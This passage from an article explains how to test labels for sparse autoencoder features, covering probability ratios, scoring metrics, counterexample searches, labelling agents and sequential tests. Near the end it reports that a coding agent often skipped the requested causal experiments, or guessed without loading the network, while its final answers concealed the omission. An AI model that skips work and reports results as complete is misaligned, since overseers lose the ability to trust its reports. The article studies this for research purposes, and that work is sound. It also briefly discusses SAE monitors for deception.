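The result is about 43 million times more probable if the rival label is right than if "plural nouns" is. Even if the analyst had initially thought "plural nouns" 1,000 times more likely than the rival, she should now prefer the rival by about 43,000 to one.

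Sentences on which the labels agree don't change the ratio. Both labels give "The keys are on the table" a probability of 0.9, so this sentence multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.9, or 1. A thousand more like it would leave the ratio at 43 million, and if she had tested only such sentences, the ratio would have stayed at 1.

The exact figure shouldn't be given much weight, because it depends on the assumed probabilities. With 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio would be about 880. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, under either label, the result for one sentence doesn't change the probabilities for the others. If the 20 sentences were ten pairs that differed only in a person's name, and both sentences in a pair always gave the same result, there would be only ten separate results. Three would be active and seven inactive, and the ratio at 0.9 and 0.1 would fall to 9⁴, or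 6,561.

A third label could fit the result better than both. If "subjects of plural verbs" is right, we would expect the feature to be active on about two sentences, and it would be active on six or more only about 1 percent of the time. Perhaps the six were sentences like "The key to the cabinets was lost", where the plural noun isn't the subject but a verb is likely to come next. The label "plural nouns with a verb likely to come next" would give the feature a 0.9 probability of being active on each of those six and a 0.1 probability on each of the other 14. The result would be about 531,000 (9⁶) times as probable under this label as under "subjects of plural verbs".

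But the analyst came up with the third label by looking at these sentences, and with enough imagination she could find something in common among almost any six sentences. She therefore has to test the label on new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that one of the most important reasons to prefer an explanation is its success on data that nobody had when it was written. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the fit enough to outweigh the complexity it adds. "Subjects of plural verbs" fails this standard if a few extra words improve the fit 531,000 times.

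### Scores that overlook a bad label

Even with well-chosen texts, the analyst needs a score that drops when the label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. In a test of six images, the neuron is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | Overlap |
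|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. Only this score singles out "pet". Looking only at images that activate the neuron, as people do when they check a label against the top passages, gives no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". Writing new examples from the label and checking whether they activate the neuron gives no reason to prefer "pet" to "dog".

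Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for any score of how well a label fits a feature. The first makes the correct concept too narrow by removing half of its examples at random, and the second makes it too broad by adding examples that don't belong. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

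The ranking form of the detection score was one of the scores that failed. A rare feature shows why. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and its label fits those 100 and another 100 where the feature is inactive. A judge who follows the label exactly accepts all the active passages and rejects 9,800 of the 9,900 inactive ones. The detection score is 0.995, although the feature is inactive on half of the passages the label fits. The overlap is 100/200, or 0.5.

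In a test with 100 random inactive passages, about one would expose the mistake. EleutherAI, a research group that builds automated labelling tools, has therefore tried taking counterexamples from passages that activate features with similar directions.

### Searching for counterexamples

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use near misses to challenge labels during the labelling procedure. These are sentences that resemble the ones that activate the feature but don't activate it themselves. Their explainer writes each label in separate components and revises it step by step, exploring a tree of possible revisions. This improved the labels, and the near misses exposed biases in existing methods, whose labels tend to be too broad.

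A search for counterexamples can also refute a whole class of labels. Several earlier studies had given the label "reasoning features" to SAE features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. A simpler rival label is that these features respond to words common in such text, such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of a range of models, layers and datasets, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature. This produced at least a small increase in activation for 45 to 90 percent of the features, and a large one for 23 to 66 percent, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

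A language model tested 248 of the remaining features in another way. It proposed a pattern that might activate each feature, then wrote text that had this pattern but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased real reasoning that had activated the feature, keeping the meaning the same. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the best original passage, and a paraphrase counted if it activated the feature less than 5 percent as strongly as that passage. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. The test identified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

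The word-insertion result is good evidence against the reasoning label for many of these features, because it compares that label with a specific rival. The result of zero out of 248 is harder to interpret. Ten rounds of searching will probably turn up a few exceptions to any label, even a good one. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels would show how many of those labels pass. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of one feature at a time would miss.

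They also steered one model with three of the features. Steering with one of them at twice its highest normal activation lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. This drop doesn't show that the feature is important for reasoning, because there is no particular reason to expect that amplifying a reasoning feature would make answers worse, and such a strong push could have damaged many other abilities. This is why the seventh step includes effects that the label doesn't predict.

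### Agents that write and test labels

Testing several labels by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to language-model agents. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four labels. It writes new text for each label, measures the feature's activation on that text, then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries another text.

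The tests often made labels narrower. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, had labeled one feature as active on negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature had a label about locks that coordinate parts of a computer program. It stayed inactive on "He turned the lock on the door", so the agent limited its label to code.

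Han and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on 12 combinations of model and layer, with ten features from each. One score measured how reliably text written from a label activated the feature, and its average rose from 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 for the agent's. The other measured how well a label predicted activations on other text, and it rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The first score favours narrow labels because it doesn't test what they leave out, just as checking new pictures of dogs couldn't reveal that "dog" was too narrow for the pet neuron. The agent had also used a similar test to refine its labels. The second score is therefore the better guide to how much the labels improved.

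Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) compare labels more directly in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each label, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, then ranks the labels on seven measures. After up to four rounds of revision, a revised label ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. These figures don't clearly show that revision improved the labels, because with four revised labels and one original, a revised label would rank first 80 percent of the time if all five were equally good.

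The individual cases are more persuasive. One label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised label added that the text was in informal French. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" ranked close together, and the agent reported that the feature had several meanings. The agent may be right, but it wrote separate prompts for each label. Before accepting a tie, it should test both labels on the same new passages, each containing either code or medicine but not both.

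None of these label tests required a prediction about the model's output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes separate labels for what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might be active on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely".

Their score for the input-side label combines two numbers: the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, $A$, and the share of near misses that don't, $B$:

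$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

A broad label with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.5$ would score 0.64, below the plain average of 0.70. On 100 features, the agent scored 91.4 percent and SAGE 78.3 percent. The agent revises its labels until they pass or it runs out of rounds, so some of its advantage may come from repeated attempts at the same kind of test.

Among the features with reliable labels for both input and output, the two labels had different meanings 70.7 percent of the time. So an analyst who tests an input-side label and assumes it also describes the feature's effect will usually be wrong, at least for features like these.

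### Stopping when the result looks good

Repeated attempts are a problem for human analysts too. Suppose an analyst checks the results after every few prompts and stops as soon as they support her label. An ordinary 5 percent significance test assumes that she fixed the number of prompts in advance. If she checks often enough, the chance of a false positive will be much higher than 5 percent.

Statisticians have developed anytime-valid tests, which remain correct whenever the analyst stops. The likelihood ratio for the 20 sentences can serve as one. Each inactive sentence multiplies it by 9 and each active sentence divides it by 9. If "plural nouns" is right, the average factor is

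$$0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1.$$

The ratio therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The analyst can check after every sentence and reject "plural nouns" as soon as the ratio reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting it wrongly. This guarantee assumes that the probability is 0.9 and that the sentences are independent.

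Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies the same idea to interventions. The analyst scores each one from 0 to 1 and wants to know the average score, $\theta$. For every possible value $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that $\theta$ is not $m$. After $n$ interventions with scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\right)$$

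where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $\theta$ really is $m$, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The analyst can therefore rule out every value against which the gambler has reached 20.

Asiaee tested this on the Mary-and-John task by changing the prompt and then restoring the activations of 13 attention heads. It took 102 runs to establish that this recovered at least 90 percent of GPT-2's original preference for the right name. An older method, which is valid whenever the test is stopped but doesn't account for how little the scores vary, needed 1,875 runs.

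The analyst can also oversample texts where the label is likely to fail, as long as she weights the results to correct for it. Suppose near misses make up 10 percent of the texts her claim covers but half of her sample. Each near miss then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each other text gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the label fails on 40 percent of the near misses and never elsewhere, the raw failure rate is 20 percent, but the weighted rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent of the texts the claim covers.

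This works only if she has specified which texts and interventions the claim covers. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a small image classifier matched the original 99 percent of the time when each of its 256 neurons had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Both numbers are correct but support different claims. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes the estimate reliable but doesn't establish that the explanation is the right one.

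Testing many features also raises the risk of false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that changing features and watching the output doesn't solve this problem when there are thousands of candidates. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, combines an anytime-valid test of ablations with a limit on the expected share of false discoveries. With the limit at 5 percent, 6 of 89 candidate features for the Mary-and-John task passed, and five of those had published labels that fitted the task. The other 83 may still play a part, because weak effects are harder to detect and other parts of the network can compensate for an ablated feature, hiding its effect.

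### When the experiment does not run

Agents that design their own causal tests often fail to complete them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), agents explained 163 components in 84 small networks. The researchers knew the right answers because they had trained the networks to follow known programs. Each agent observed a component, proposed a role for it, then planned and ran an intervention to test the proposal.

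In a sample that people checked, the proposals from the three strongest models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. The tests were less reliable. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error. 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim. One agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to test this by changing the component and checking whether performance fell, but performance would also fall if the component examined each word separately.

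Newer models probably write more reliable code, but a working program doesn't help if the experiment can't separate the rival explanations. Agents may also skip the experiment. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the tasks without a fixed procedure, it ran a causal intervention in only 15. It relied on observation in 12, and in the other 4 it guessed the task from examples without loading the network. It still described the overall task correctly as often as the agent that followed the procedure, so someone who read only its final answers would not have noticed the missing interventions. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for people to review.

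### How much testing does a label need?

Running the full procedure on every feature would be wasteful. EleutherAI estimated that automated labelling of 1.5 million features in GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, or less than one cent per feature. The agent that writes separate input-side and output-side labels uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, so labelling the same 1.5 million would take more than a trillion tokens. Claude Code, without a spending limit, used 13.3 million tokens per feature on a sample of 25.

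For a few important labels, these costs are modest. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor for each combination of model, layer and dataset, including the search for counterexamples. The necessary tests also depend on how people will use the label. This table builds on the standards that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose for different claims about features:

| Use of the label | Tests that matter most |
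|---|---|
| Searching a dictionary for ideas | Unseen passages |
| Detecting something in a model's inputs or outputs | Near misses, text from new sources, and comparison with a classifier trained on the same activations |
| Steering a model | The effect on new prompts, side effects, and comparison with simpler ways of steering |
| Explaining how a model reached an answer | All eight steps, plus tests for other routes through the network |

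A company that monitors a model with one fixed SAE needs to test its labels on near misses, which for a "deception" label would include spy novels, poker advice and honest discussions of fraud. It should also test them on text from the setting where the monitor will run, because a label that works on web pages may fail on a model's private reasoning. It doesn't need to check whether the same feature appears in an SAE trained with a new seed, since it will keep using the dictionary it has. Someone who wants to claim that the *network* has a deception feature also needs the new-seed test, the random control and the interventions.

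An inaccurate label may do little harm when a feature is used for steering. If amplifying the feature reliably shortens a model's answers without changing anything else, the feature is useful for that purpose even if its label is "formal letters". The label becomes a problem when someone relies on it to predict what the feature will do on an untested prompt.
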